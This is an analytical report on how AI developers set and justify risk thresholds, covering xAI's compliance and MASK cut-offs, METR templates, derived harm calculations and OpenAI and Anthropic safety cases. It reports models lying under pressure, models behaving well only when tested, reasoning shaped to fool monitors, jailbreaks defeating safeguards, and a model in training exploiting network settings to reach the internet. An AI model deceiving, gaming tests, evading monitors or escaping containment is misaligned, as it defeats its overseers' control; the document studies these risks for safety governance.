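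For more capable models, METR's template has companies publish two numbers for each threshold. One is an "early warning" score, below which the company is confident that the model lacks the dangerous capability. The other is its best estimate of how a model with that capability would score. The gap between them is the safety margin. If the two numbers were 55% and 75%, a model that scored 65% would need more tests, but the company would not have to conclude that it was dangerous. Publishing both numbers lets outsiders assess whether 75% is a reasonable estimate and whether 20 points is a large enough margin, which they could not do if the company published only a single "conservative" cut-off.

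A very low cut-off also has drawbacks. In the invented example, about four out of five models above the cut-off are harmless, and each would go through expensive tests. As models improve, a low cut-off stops distinguishing between them, as has largely happened with the 60% cut-off on WMDP-Chem.

Karnofsky anticipated this problem in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, which the Carnegie Endowment (2024) published three months after his primer. Most tests at the time used tasks much easier than anything needed for a catastrophe. He thought these tests could reassure people about the models of 2024 but might not for later ones. He therefore proposed adding "limit evals", the hardest tests that developers could in principle run. In one, a model would guide an amateur through an entire harmless task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. Such a test is expensive,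 but its result is much better evidence about the tripwire capability than a quiz score.

A verbal threshold is easier to justify than a score. In an example for cyberattacks, METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a later template, treats a model as an unacceptable risk if it can carry out the kind of attack usually associated with states, without human help and for no more than the cost of hiring experts. The stated justification is that such a model would significantly lower the barriers to sophisticated attacks. There is no comparable justification for setting a cut-off on a quiz at 55% rather than 50%. METR says it does not consider its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which still contains placeholders, to be state of the art.

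### Publishing a number so that others can dispute it

A published cut-off gives critics something definite to challenge, even if its author cannot prove it is right. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) shows how useful this can be. It tests language models on document work in regulated financial firms, such as extracting fees from fund documents or screening names against a list.

The study compares two standards. A tool meets the "demonstration bar" if it handles one case correctly, once. The "production bar" has four requirements:

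- The tool gets at least 99% of items right across all cases and repeated runs.
- The same input always produces the same output.
- At least 95% of the passages it cites really occur in the source document.
- Its stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, with a score of at least 0.70. This means that a randomly chosen right answer has at least a 70% chance of carrying more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

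Ahuja tested 72 combinations of task, model and tool design. Of these, 57 passed the demonstration bar and 32 passed the production bar. Ahuja calls the bars "practitioner-elicited, not derived", says they reflect one operator's view, and publishes them in full so that others can dispute them.

The published breakdown shows which cut-offs are worth disputing. Of the 25 combinations that passed only the first bar, 22 failed on accuracy and the other three failed on reproducibility alone. All 25 would still fail if Ahuja dropped the requirements for citations and confidence, so it makes no difference to them whether 95% or 0.70 is too strict. Lowering only the accuracy cut-off would let at most two of them pass, because the other 20 accuracy failures also missed another requirement.

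Ahuja was also right not to set a cut-off for the reproducibility of summaries. Two summaries of the same document never have identical wording, so a test of reproducibility would need a cut-off for how similar they must be. Rather than invent one, Ahuja assessed the summaries on the other three requirements.

Cut-offs for dangerous capabilities are harder to correct from experience than cut-offs for compliance. A financial firm that adopts the 99% cut-off can find out from audits and complaints whether it was too lax, and then change it. A cut-off for help with biological weapons produces almost no such feedback. If no attack follows a release, the cut-off may have been right, needlessly strict, or too lax but never tested by a capable attacker. Critics can still improve the test and the reasoning behind the cut-off, but they will rarely learn from experience whether the value itself was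 right.

### xAI's two numbers

xAI came closer than most developers to putting this approach into practice. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, xAI (2025) set two numerical cut-offs for deployment. On an internal test of biology and chemistry requests, developed with SecureBio, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones. On a public test of honesty called MASK, it had to lie less than half the time.

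MASK compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. In one item, the model plays a zoo's marketing assistant and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model says yes but gives a different answer when asked neutrally, MASK counts the yes as a lie.

xAI gave no reason for either value. The post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025), from the AI Lab Watch blog, argues that 50% would be far too high even if MASK measured the right thing. Evasions and refusals don't count as lies, so a model can meet the criterion without being honest most of the time. Grok 2, for example, lied in 63% of cases but gave an honest answer in only 14%. The post also argues that lying on instruction has little to do with the more serious danger, a model that hides goals of its own. A model released a week after the framework had a dishonesty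 rate of 71.9%.

The post is less critical of the 5% cut-off, calling it a step in the right direction. But xAI did not say whether the rate covers "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A low rate per request also may not stop a user who keeps trying. Outsiders could raise these objections only because xAI had published a number, and defenders of provisional cut-offs hope for this kind of scrutiny.

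The later versions are less encouraging. In its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* of December 2025, xAI (2025) repeated its plan to add more thresholds but had added none. It also kept both values without explanation, even though its definition of catastrophe had changed. The August version focused on events with more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the December version adopted a Californian legal definition that starts at 50 people killed or seriously injured. A cut-off derived from tolerable harm should at least have come up for review when the definition of that harm changed.

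xAI removed both numbers from the version that took effect on 30 June 2026. xAI (2026) now promises to apply acceptance criteria with a "margin of security" and to make an overall judgement from all the available evidence. It also promises to estimate the probability and severity of harm, which the earlier versions did not. The new approach could well be better, but xAI does not give numerical criteria, state the size of the margin, or say what was wrong with the old cut-offs. Critics had specific cut-offs to dispute for ten months, and xAI then withdrew them without offering better ones.

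A provisional number can also last too long. Karnofsky hoped that voluntary commitments would serve as prototypes for regulation, so he would count it a success if a well-tested cut-off became a standard, but the danger is that an untested one could too. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, and the EU's code of practice calls for measurable risk tiers. A company that must publish a threshold but has no method for setting one can easily copy another company's. Once several companies use 5%, it may look like an industry consensus, even though the first company never explained why it chose that number.

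METR's template leaves these cells blank, which reduces this risk, because many companies would probably have adopted 45% if the template had included it. But critics can't dispute a value that isn't there. It might be safer to publish the value with the reason for it and an expiry date.

### Tripwires and permissions

Defenders of provisional cut-offs reasonably argue that a tripwire can be useful even when nobody knows the right value, because it only triggers closer scrutiny and does not certify that a model is safe. The Frontier Model Forum likewise describes thresholds as points at which a model's potential risks warrant "deeper inspection". In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Chris Painter, METR's policy director, describes thresholds that trigger stricter information security when crossed. A developer runs some unnecessary tests if a tripwire is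 somewhat too low, and a later check may still catch the problem if it is somewhat too high.

Magic, a developer of coding models, uses benchmark scores in this way. METR quotes its policy, which requires Magic to have adequate tests for dangerous capabilities ready by the time its models exceed certain scores. If the tests are not ready, Magic halts further development until they are. These scores need not mark the point where models become dangerous, as long as they come early enough to leave time to prepare the tests.

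Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, also in METR's comparison, had a similar trigger for a full assessment. One condition was a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of the resources behind a model, and the other was six months' worth of improvements in how people adapt and use a model. Anthropic said it used calendar time because it did not yet have a more precise way to measure those improvements. The reason is modest, but readers can infer from it that a more precise measure would make the six-month figure obsolete.

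The reply fails if the same cut-off also serves as permission to deploy. The wording of a policy does not always make clear whether it does, so it helps to look at what happens on each side of the cut-off.

| Cut-off | On the safe side | On the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Magic's benchmark scores | Development continues, but Magic must still develop tests before deploying frontier coding models | Development stops unless the tests are ready |
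| Anthropic's trigger (version 2.2) | No further testing, unless the responsible officer asks for it | Full assessment |
| METR's template | The company considers the model safe to develop and deploy | Fuller tests and safeguards to match |
| xAI's criteria (August 2025) | The risk of deployment is acceptable | xAI may still deploy if it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks |

Only Magic's cut-off works purely as a tripwire. Anthropic's and METR's are also permissions in practice, because a model that doesn't cross them needs no further test. METR's template reduces the risk of clearing a dangerous model by requiring low scores on every test and excluding models with special training on biological or chemical data. But it still relies on the assumption that the tests rarely miss a dangerous model. In the invented example, a 50% miss rate would be tolerable in a first filter but a serious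 flaw in a final check.

xAI's criteria had the weakest position of the four. The company called them "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment", so a model that met them had an acceptable risk by definition. But the same framework allowed for cases in which the expected benefits of a release outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies. A good result therefore counted as permission, while a bad one did not clearly count as a prohibition. With a tripwire it is the other way round: a bad result obliges the developer to act, and a good one settles nothing.

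Compliance cut-offs are especially likely to become permissions because developers measure the compliance rate after adding safeguards, often as the last step before release. Capability tests can come early, with other tests still to follow. A developer could still use a 5% compliance cut-off as a tripwire, sending a model above it back for more safety training and a model below it to testers who try to break its safeguards. The AI Lab Watch post criticised xAI for leaving out this adversarial testing.

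## The case for deriving cut-offs from a stated tolerable risk

A developer can also start from the amount of harm it will tolerate and work back to a test score. If critics ask why its compliance cut-off is 5% rather than 2%, it can show them the calculation, and they can say which step they reject. xAI could not do this for either of its numbers. But the calculation needs estimates that nobody can yet make with much confidence. Koessler and colleagues favour the method, but do not want release decisions to depend on it alone.

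### From a limit on harm to a limit on ability

Under their proposal, a company first states a risk threshold. It then builds risk models, which trace how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm, and uses them to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that threshold. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company bases its release decisions mainly on testing its models against it. US nuclear regulators similarly use their safety goals to help decide which general requirements all plants should meet.

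Most other industries are more direct. They estimate the risk of each project and compare the estimate with the limit. Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in this:

- A limit on harm can use the same unit, such as expected deaths per year, for every kind of risk. Without a common unit, a company could be strict about hacking and lax about biology without noticing.
- A company that has tied its estimates to a decision cannot easily file them away and carry on.
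- The limit does not prescribe particular safeguards, so companies can look for cheaper or better ones, and regulators do not lock in the methods of today.

Their main objection is that the risk estimates are poor. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold intelligence on attackers and on society's weak points. A general-purpose model also has too many effects to estimate them all, so someone has to decide which ones count.

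A limit on harm also gives a company that wants to release a model an incentive to underestimate the risk. The limit stops the company from redefining acceptable risk after the fact, but the company can still produce a low estimate, and the uncertainty makes that estimate easy to defend. Koessler and colleagues suggest outside assessors, or separate assessors for each stage of an attack, so that no single person controls the final figure.

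For these reasons they want risk estimates to inform decisions without determining them. A company whose estimate exceeds the limit might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests. They would even let a company keep a capability threshold that its own estimates suggest is too lax, if the capability has large benefits or the estimates look unreliable. That is sensible while the estimates are so uncertain, but a company could then state a limit and never change a decision because of it. Outsiders could check whether this was happening only if the company published its estimates and its reasons for overriding them.

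### What the two possible mistakes cost

A company can make a mistake by withholding a harmless model or by releasing a harmful one. How sure it should be that a model is harmless before releasing it depends on how bad each mistake would be compared with the other.

Let *W* be the cost of wrongly withholding a model, such as delayed medical research and lost income, and *H* the cost of wrongly releasing one. If *p* is the probability that the model would cause serious harm, the expected cost of releasing it is *pH*, and the expected cost of withholding it is (1 − *p*)*W*. Releasing is the better choice when

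*pH* < (1 − *p*)*W*, which is the same as *p* < *W* / (*W* + *H*).

If a wrongful release is 99 times as bad as a wrongful delay, the company should release the model only if the probability of serious harm is below 1%. If it is 9 times as bad, the limit is 10%, and if it is 999 times as bad, the limit is 0.1%. The limit depends only on this ratio, so people can use the rule without agreeing on a dollar value for either mistake.

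The ratio also depends on how the model is released. *H* is higher for downloadable weights, which a developer cannot recall, than for an API. The same model might therefore face a limit of 1% for an API and 0.1% for its weights.

The rule gives a cut-off on a probability, which the analyst still has to convert into a test score. In the invented test from the discussion of provisional cut-offs, analysts began with a 10% chance that the model was dangerous, or odds of 1 to 9. A limit of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, one-eleventh of the starting odds, so harmless models must be at least 11 times as likely as dangerous ones to get the score that permits release. On that test, 60% of harmless models and 5% of dangerous ones scored below the cut-off, a ratio of 12, so a low score is just enough to justify release. If 6% of dangerous models scored that low, the ratio would be 10 and a low score would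 not be enough.

Doctors face the same problem when they must decide whether to treat a patient without a certain diagnosis. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) sets out a well-known version of the rule. It has two cut-offs for the probability of disease, because the doctor can also do another test before deciding. The doctor neither tests nor treats below the lower cut-off, tests between the two, and treats at once above the upper one. An AI developer can also test further before deciding, and this option is most valuable when the probability of harm is close to the limit.

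Statisticians have had a similar dispute about the 0.05 significance level, the conventional limit on how often a test may report an effect when none exists. When a large group of researchers proposed lowering the default to 0.005 for claims of new discoveries, Daniël Lakens and colleagues replied in *Justify Your Alpha* (2018) that researchers should choose a level when they design a study and give their reasons for it, rather than rely on any default. The same reply applies to people who argue over whether a compliance cut-off should be 5% or 20% without saying how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

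### Working out a compliance cut-off

The next example uses invented numbers throughout. Suppose that a developer will tolerate $10 million of added harm a year from one type of attack. It expects 1,000 malicious attempts a year, each consisting of a single request to the model. When the model complies, its answer is correct 70% of the time. A correct answer leads to a successful attack in 0.1% of cases, and each success causes $1 billion of damage. If *c* is the compliance rate, the expected harm is

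1,000 × *c* × 0.70 × 0.001 × $1 billion = *c* × $700 million a year.

This stays within the $10 million limit if *c* is no more than about 1.4%. The result changes with the inputs:

| Accuracy | Chance that a correct answer leads to success | Highest acceptable compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| 45% | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| 70% | 0.01% | 14% |
| 45% | 0.01% | 22% |

The calculation can justify a cut-off stricter than xAI's 5% or one close to the 20% in the FAR.AI blog post. The right choice depends mostly on how often a correct answer leads to a successful attack. A large error in the accuracy score matters much less, because accuracy can vary only between 0 and 100%, while estimates of the chance of success could easily differ by a factor of ten or more.

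If the accuracy figure comes from a multiple-choice test, correcting it for guessing makes it a better input, because an attacker's questions are open-ended. With four options per question, the correction lowers 45% to about 27%, which raises the acceptable compliance rate from 2.2% to about 3.8%.

Assuming one request per attempt is more dangerous, because real users can try again. If each attacker makes ten independent tries, a compliance rate of 1.4% per request means about 13% of attackers will get an answer. To keep that share at 1.4%, the rate per request would have to be about 0.14%. Tries are not fully independent, since a model that refuses a request once will often refuse it again, so the right cut-off per request is probably between 0.14% and 1.4%.

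The tolerable harm must also cover every route to harm that the developer has in mind. Koessler and colleagues describe how US regulators once set separate limits for three dangers of a rocket launch (explosive debris, toxic release and blast), each at 30 in a million. The regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for the total risk, about the sum of the three. In the invented example, a developer that wanted to keep the total harm from four equally risky types of attack within $10 million would tolerate $2.5 million from each, and the compliance cut-off would fall to about 0.36%.

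Testing a strict cut-off takes many requests. For the whole 95% confidence interval for its compliance rate to lie below 1.4%, a model would have to refuse every one of at least 257 requests. The FAR.AI comparison used only 39. A developer that derives its cut-off before it designs the test can make the test large enough.

### Why accuracy and compliance need a joint limit

The formula multiplies accuracy by compliance. With the first set of inputs, the harm is tolerable whenever the product is no more than 1%. The boundary between acceptable and unacceptable models is therefore a curve on a chart of the two scores, because the more accurate a model is, the lower its compliance must be. Two separate cut-offs form a corner instead, and some models fall between the corner and the curve.

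Suppose an analyst uses the four verdicts of the FAR.AI scheme, with cut-offs of 60% for accuracy and 1.5% for compliance. Three invented models show what can go wrong:

| Model | Accuracy | Compliance | Verdict from two cut-offs | Expected added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 10% | Usable for now | $55 million |
| B | 62% | 1.6% | Fix first | $9.9 million |
| C | 95% | 1.4% | API only | $13.3 million |

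The scheme would allow the release of model A, which exceeds the $10 million limit more than fivefold, because its accuracy is slightly below 60%. It would also allow an API for model C, which is over the limit too. It would block only model B, which is the only one within the limit.

A developer that prefers a simple, cautious rule can clear only models that comply with at most 1% of requests. This rule would still block model B, but if the inputs are right, every model it clears will have an expected harm within the limit, because no model can be more than 100% accurate.

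The same formula can be applied to the four real models in the FAR.AI comparison, although the harm inputs are still invented. The product of accuracy and compliance is about 35–38% for GPT-4o, 7–11% for o1, 6–8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5–7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. All four are far above a limit of 1%. If a correct answer is ten times less likely to lead to a successful attack, the limit rises to 10%. Claude and Gemini then pass, and o1 could pass or fail. GPT-4o fails at both limits, and this result no longer depends on whether 72% accuracy counts as "high".

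### Measuring the attacker's effort

A compliance rate treats each request as a separate event, but a determined attacker may spend weeks looking for a way around the safeguards. A more realistic calculation would use the time this takes. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a developer could do this and compare the result with a limit on yearly harm, *T*. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also proposes safety cases for misuse, which should show that the risk is "tolerably low", and a developer could test a claim like that against a numerical value of *T*.

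The developer first hires a red team to try to get past the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and each member tries to get useful answers to as many as possible. Graders score the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the answer from a version with no safeguards. The developer then plots a curve for each member, showing how the number of requests fulfilled rises with the hours spent. If it would have banned a member's account, it adds the time needed to get a new one to that member's hours.

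The next step converts time into harm. Experts estimate how many people attempt an attack each year, how much damage a success causes, how long attackers persist, and how the chance of success grows with the time invested. The developer then calculates the expected harm with the safeguarded model available and subtracts the expected harm with no AI assistant at all. (The paper's printed formula for the second figure uses the success curve for the model without safeguards, which is probably a misprint.)

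As a much simplified example, suppose 20 people a year attempt an attack that would cause $100 million of damage, and anyone who persists long enough has a 10% chance of success.

| Situation | Time needed | Attackers who persist that long | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 200 days | 5% | $10 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 60 days | 40% | $80 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 150 days | 10% | $20 million |

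Without safeguards, the assistant adds $70 million of harm a year. The safeguards delay an attacker by 90 days and reduce the added harm to $10 million, which is exactly the limit from the earlier example. The derived cut-off for the developer's red team is therefore a delay of at least 90 days. If someone finds a faster method that reduces an attacker's total time to 100 days, and 20% of attackers persist that long, the added harm rises to $30 million and the model is over the limit.

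Clymer and colleagues expect such discoveries, because far more people attack a model after its release than before. They therefore want the red team to keep working during deployment, and the developer to repair the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk is heading above *T*. They admit that the month is arbitrary, but they test it in a simulation with example settings, in which someone publishes a jailbreak that defeats the safeguards on every request. The risk takes about three months to exceed *T*, because attackers still need time to carry out their plans, so a response within one month would be fast enough. A developer could test any provisional number in its own policy in the same way.

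In Clymer and colleagues' approach, the developer releases a model only if the estimated risk is below *T*, which gives the risk estimate a more direct role than Koessler and colleagues recommend. Yet Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They assume, for example, that an assistant affects risk only by saving attackers time. The approach is also hard to use for attacks that need only a few requests, since the harm could occur before the developer has time to respond. Cautious estimates help with uncertainty, but if every estimate is cautious, the developer may keep raising false alarms.

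### Margins and baselines

A derived cut-off needs a safety margin because its inputs are uncertain. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. For models with downloadable weights, they suggest a capability threshold about halfway to the level of a human expert.

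They would also ignore safeguards when setting some thresholds, because users can get around safeguards or train them away. In the invented example, if anyone can remove a model's refusals, its compliance rate is effectively 100%, and its accuracy would have to be 1% or less to keep the expected harm within $10 million. With those inputs, no useful model could be released as downloadable weights. A developer that wanted to release one would have to argue that attacks are rarer, less likely to succeed or less damaging than the example assumes.

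A developer could also add a margin by requiring the upper end of the confidence interval, instead of the measured value, to be below the threshold, as Raman and colleagues suggest. Suppose that a model is unacceptable if it raises people's chance of completing a harmful task by 25 percentage points or more. In an invented trial, 5 of 50 people succeed without the model and 12 of 50 succeed with it. The measured uplift is 14 points, but the 95% interval runs from roughly zero to 28, so the developer could not release the model unless a larger trial brought the upper end below 25.

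The 25-point figure comes from Raman and colleagues' illustration for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They would treat a model as an intolerable risk if it raises an attacker's probability of success by at least 25 percentage points, or improves the accuracy or completeness of attack plans by the same amount. They want the threshold to be well above the smallest effect a study can detect, so that developers are not punished for measuring carefully, but below the level of severe danger. They note that 25 points roughly matches a warning level Anthropic has used.

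These considerations give a range for the cut-off, but they do not single out 25 points. Raman and colleagues also do not say how much harm a 25-point increase would cause, which depends on the number of attempts. If a successful attack causes $1 billion of harm, a 25-point increase in the chance of success adds $250 million of expected harm per attempt. Keeping the added harm within $10 million a year would allow only one attempt every 25 years. A 25-point cut-off may be far too high for a common type of attack, and a developer would have to estimate the number of attempts to find out.

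Raman and colleagues' cut-off for deception has the same weakness. A model that can tell tests from real use might behave well only when tested, which would make all its other scores unreliable. They provisionally set the limit at 60% accuracy in telling the two apart. A model with no such ability would be right half the time by chance, which justifies a cut-off above 50% but not the choice of 60% over 55% or 65%. They say they have low confidence in this number.

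The size of the added harm also depends on the baseline. Studies of uplift usually compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet. Some developers would prefer to compare a new model with those already available. Raman and colleagues call this a slippery slope, especially for models with downloadable weights. Suppose each new model adds $9 million of expected harm a year compared with the one before. Every release is within the $10 million limit, but ten releases together add $90 million a year. A fixed baseline prevents this. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 compared models with the information available on the internet in 2023.

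Some comparisons between models avoid the slippery slope. METR's template for less advanced developers clears only models that score well below those already released, so each release leaves the baseline unchanged.

### When conditions change

A derived cut-off goes out of date when its inputs change. Attackers learn, other models appear and defences improve, and a compliance rate of 1.4% that was acceptable in January may be too high by June. Good evidence of this problem comes from financial crime, where analysts can check their cut-offs against real outcomes.

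Bhatt and Sharma (2026), in *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets*, studied software for detecting money laundering in Bitcoin transactions. The software estimates the probability that each transaction is illicit and flags it for investigation if the estimate is above a cut-off. The study used 46,564 transactions, already labelled as legal or illicit, from 49 successive periods. Bhatt and Sharma assumed that missing an illicit transaction causes 10 times the loss of a false alarm, or 25 times in a second version. For each period, they trained a simple statistical model on up to ten earlier periods, chose the cut-off that would have minimised total loss in those earlier periods, and applied it to the new transactions.

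They compared the resulting costs with those of the best cut-off for each period, chosen with hindsight. The cut-off based on past data cost on average 1.97 times as much at the 10-to-1 ratio and 2.23 times as much at 25 to 1. Periods with low costs strongly affect these averages. The total cost over all periods was 51% higher at 10 to 1 and 75% higher at 25 to 1.

Some of this gap was inevitable, because a cut-off chosen after seeing the answers can never do worse than one chosen in advance, as it must be in practice. Bhatt and Sharma did not test an arbitrary cut-off, such as 50%, so their results do not show that deriving a cut-off is worse than guessing one.

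Under the error-cost rule, if the software's estimates had been accurate probabilities, the best cut-off at the 10-to-1 ratio would have been 1/(1 + 10), or 9.1%, in every period, however common illicit transactions were. The cut-offs that Bhatt and Sharma derived averaged 19.8% and varied considerably. The ratio never changed, so the instability came from the link between the software's estimates and the real probabilities. For an AI developer, the tolerable risk can stay the same for years, and the corresponding weak point is converting a test score into a probability of harm.

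Supporters of derived cut-offs reply that a developer can update the inputs in public. If the expected number of attempts in the earlier example rises from 1,000 to 3,000 a year, the compliance cut-off falls from 1.4% to about 0.5%, and everyone can see why. When a cut-off without a derivation goes out of date, nobody can point to the assumption that has failed.

Updating a cut-off with recent data can make it worse. Bhatt and Sharma tried resetting theirs using only the latest two, three, five or seven periods of data. At the 10-to-1 ratio, the average cost was 202 without the update and between 197 and 222 with it. At 25 to 1, every update made the result worse. The shorter windows contained too little data, so the new cut-offs partly followed random variation, even though each period had about 950 labelled transactions on average. A developer worried about biological weapons has almost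 no recorded attacks to learn from, so frequently adjusting its cut-off in response to a few incidents could easily make it worse.

Some changes are easier to detect than a shift in the number of attackers. A red team can find out within days that a new jailbreak has halved the time it takes to defeat the safeguards, and a developer can measure a new model's accuracy before releasing it. Updates based on such tests are more trustworthy than those based on a handful of incidents.

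Open updating also gives a company under pressure more numbers to adjust. If the developer in the invented example halved its estimates of the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per success, each change might look modest, but together they would raise the compliance cut-off from 1.4% to 11%. A rule like METR's on approving policy changes in advance would have to cover every input to a derived cut-off.

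## The case for arguing from all the evidence instead of a fixed cut-off

A derived cut-off is only as reliable as the estimates behind it, and those estimates are weak for the worst harms. Some researchers and companies would rather judge a model on everything they know about it, including test scores, red-team results, records of how staff have used it and the safeguards around it, so that no single score settles the decision.

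### What a single score leaves out

A test covers only part of what makes a model dangerous, and its result depends on the test conditions. Without the refusal rates, for example, the 15-point gap between GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6 Astra would look like a difference in knowledge of biology.

Several weak pieces of evidence can also justify a decision that none of them would justify alone. Suppose analysts give a new model a 10% chance of being dangerous and will release it only if that chance falls below 1%. They run three tests, and a harmless model is three times as likely to pass each one as a dangerous model. One pass lowers the chance of danger to 3.6%, which isn't enough. Three passes lower it to 0.4% if the tests miss danger for unrelated reasons. But if a dangerous model could pass all three by the same trick, such as recognising when it is in a test, the chance stays at 3.6% after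 all three passes. Separate cut-offs on the three tests would give the same verdict in both cases. Analysts who have to write out their reasoning must say whether the tests are independent.

Tests also stop separating models as scores rise, as happened with the 60% cut-off on WMDP-Chem. A company can raise the cut-off or write a harder test, but both take time, and new models arrive quickly. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi complained that OpenAI had its next flagship model ready for release less than a month after GPT-6 Astra.

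When a product's launch depends on a number, developers have a reason to improve the number itself. A company that needs a compliance rate below 5% on a familiar set of requests can train its model to refuse requests of that kind. The rate will fall even if the model still answers the same requests when users reword them.

OpenAI's training guidelines, published in September 2026, address a similar problem. The company's monitors look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines advise developers to hide this reasoning from the automated graders that score the model's work. If harmless-looking reasoning earned higher scores, a model could learn to produce it while still misbehaving, and the monitors would miss the misbehaviour.

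A company can train a model to give the desired result on one test more easily than across a whole body of evidence. But the company can still choose which tests to run and which results to emphasise, so a wide range of evidence does not by itself make the judgement honest.

### How a safety case works

The most developed form of this approach is the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a "defensible" argument for deploying a system in a given context. It starts with a claim, such as "this training run can continue without serious harm to outsiders". The developer divides the claim into smaller, checkable claims, gives evidence for each, and explains why the evidence is enough.

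Such a safety case could draw on OpenAI's public descriptions of its safeguards. The table below arranges some of that material as an illustration, and is not OpenAI's own safety case.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What the argument must also show |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot reach the internet | Results when teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to break out | The model in training is no better at escaping than those teams |
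| Monitors would notice misbehaviour | Automated checks on the model's internal activity as it writes, with further investigation of anything suspicious | The checks also catch kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before |
| Staff could stop the model in time | A system that halts its output within 35 seconds of a command | Staff would give the command before the model did serious damage |

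The 35-second figure comes from IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's safety policy of November 2026. Staff may take much longer than that to give the command. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the time limits that OpenAI set in August. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. In the most serious cases, staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. If those limits still apply, an agent could keep working for about an hour, and the safety case would have to show that the agent could not do serious damage in that time.

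New evidence can also refute one of the smaller claims. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a mistake in OpenAI's network settings and gained limited internet access, so the claim about containment was false for that run. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家.

The kind of argument a developer can make changes as models improve. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) distinguish four kinds. The simplest is that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, which is also what a developer tries to show with a low capability score. For a more capable model, the developer must argue either that its control measures are strong enough or that the model is trustworthy despite its abilities. For much more powerful systems, the developer might have to rely on the judgement of credible AI advisers. OpenAI makes a similar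 shift over the life of a single model, relying mostly on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure how the model will behave, and more on the model's alignment as more people get access.

### Safety cases at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, covers reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model gets rewards for completing tasks well. The company believes developers should need structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

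The guidelines include rules for the people who make the decision. thezvi lists several of them:

- Staff put their objections in writing and describe in advance how the run could go wrong.
- The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist approve the run.
- The developer gives a complete account of the remaining risks.
- Staff are able to pause the run and return to an earlier version of the model.

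thezvi calls this a good list to aim for, but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One worry is that such lists cover only the dangers that someone has thought of.

The Indian Express points out that the September guidelines apply only to training, but OpenAI's November policy also covers deployment. At each stage, staff judge whether all the protections together are enough for the model's capabilities and the access it will have. The same model could therefore pass the review for use by employees but fail the one for public release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of senior staff, may review these judgements, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI says that safety cases and its other new requirements have slowed its releases.

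Anthropic's Risk Reports take a similar form. They became a central part of its policy in February 2026, when the company also changed its thresholds. Each report explains how the models' abilities, the ways they could cause harm and the safeguards fit together, and gives an overall judgement of the risk. Anthropic had made a similar commitment for one type of risk in 2025. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a LessWrong post, quotes its promise of an "affirmative case" about models that pursue their own goals. Anthropic would identify the main risks and explain how it had reduced them "to acceptable levels". Readers can check that explanation, but they also need to know what level of risk the company considers acceptable.

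### Reducing risk as far as practicable

ALARP, the rule of reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable, offers a different way to decide without a fixed cut-off on a score. Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, apply this rule to computer models that support engineering decisions. Some of them work at the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's regulator for workplace safety. Their example is an image classifier that looks for flaws in X-rays of welds, and they propose five steps for a safety auditor:

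1. Establish which decisions depend on the model. A wrong output causes harm only if someone acts on it, for example by leaving a cracked weld unrepaired.
2. Check that the operator has looked for the ways the model can fail and has estimated how often it fails, including the uncertainty. A few well-chosen examples or a single accuracy score are not enough.
3. Match the amount of testing to the possible consequences. Review the case again after retraining, a change in operations or unexpected results from monitoring.
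4. Make sure that named people are responsible for development, independent checks, monitoring and risk management.
5. Record the evidence that the remaining risk is tolerable and that reducing it further would be disproportionate.

In the weld example, the classifier correctly identified all 60 test welds with "lack of penetration", a flaw in which the weld metal doesn't go deep enough. Di Francesco and colleagues still estimate a chance of about 1 in 64 that it would pass such a weld as sound. Under their assumptions, the resulting failure would cost about £97,500 on average, so relying on the classifier adds roughly £1,500 of expected loss for each weld with this flaw. A human inspector, whom they assume to be perfect, costs £350 per X-ray and is therefore the better choice for these welds.

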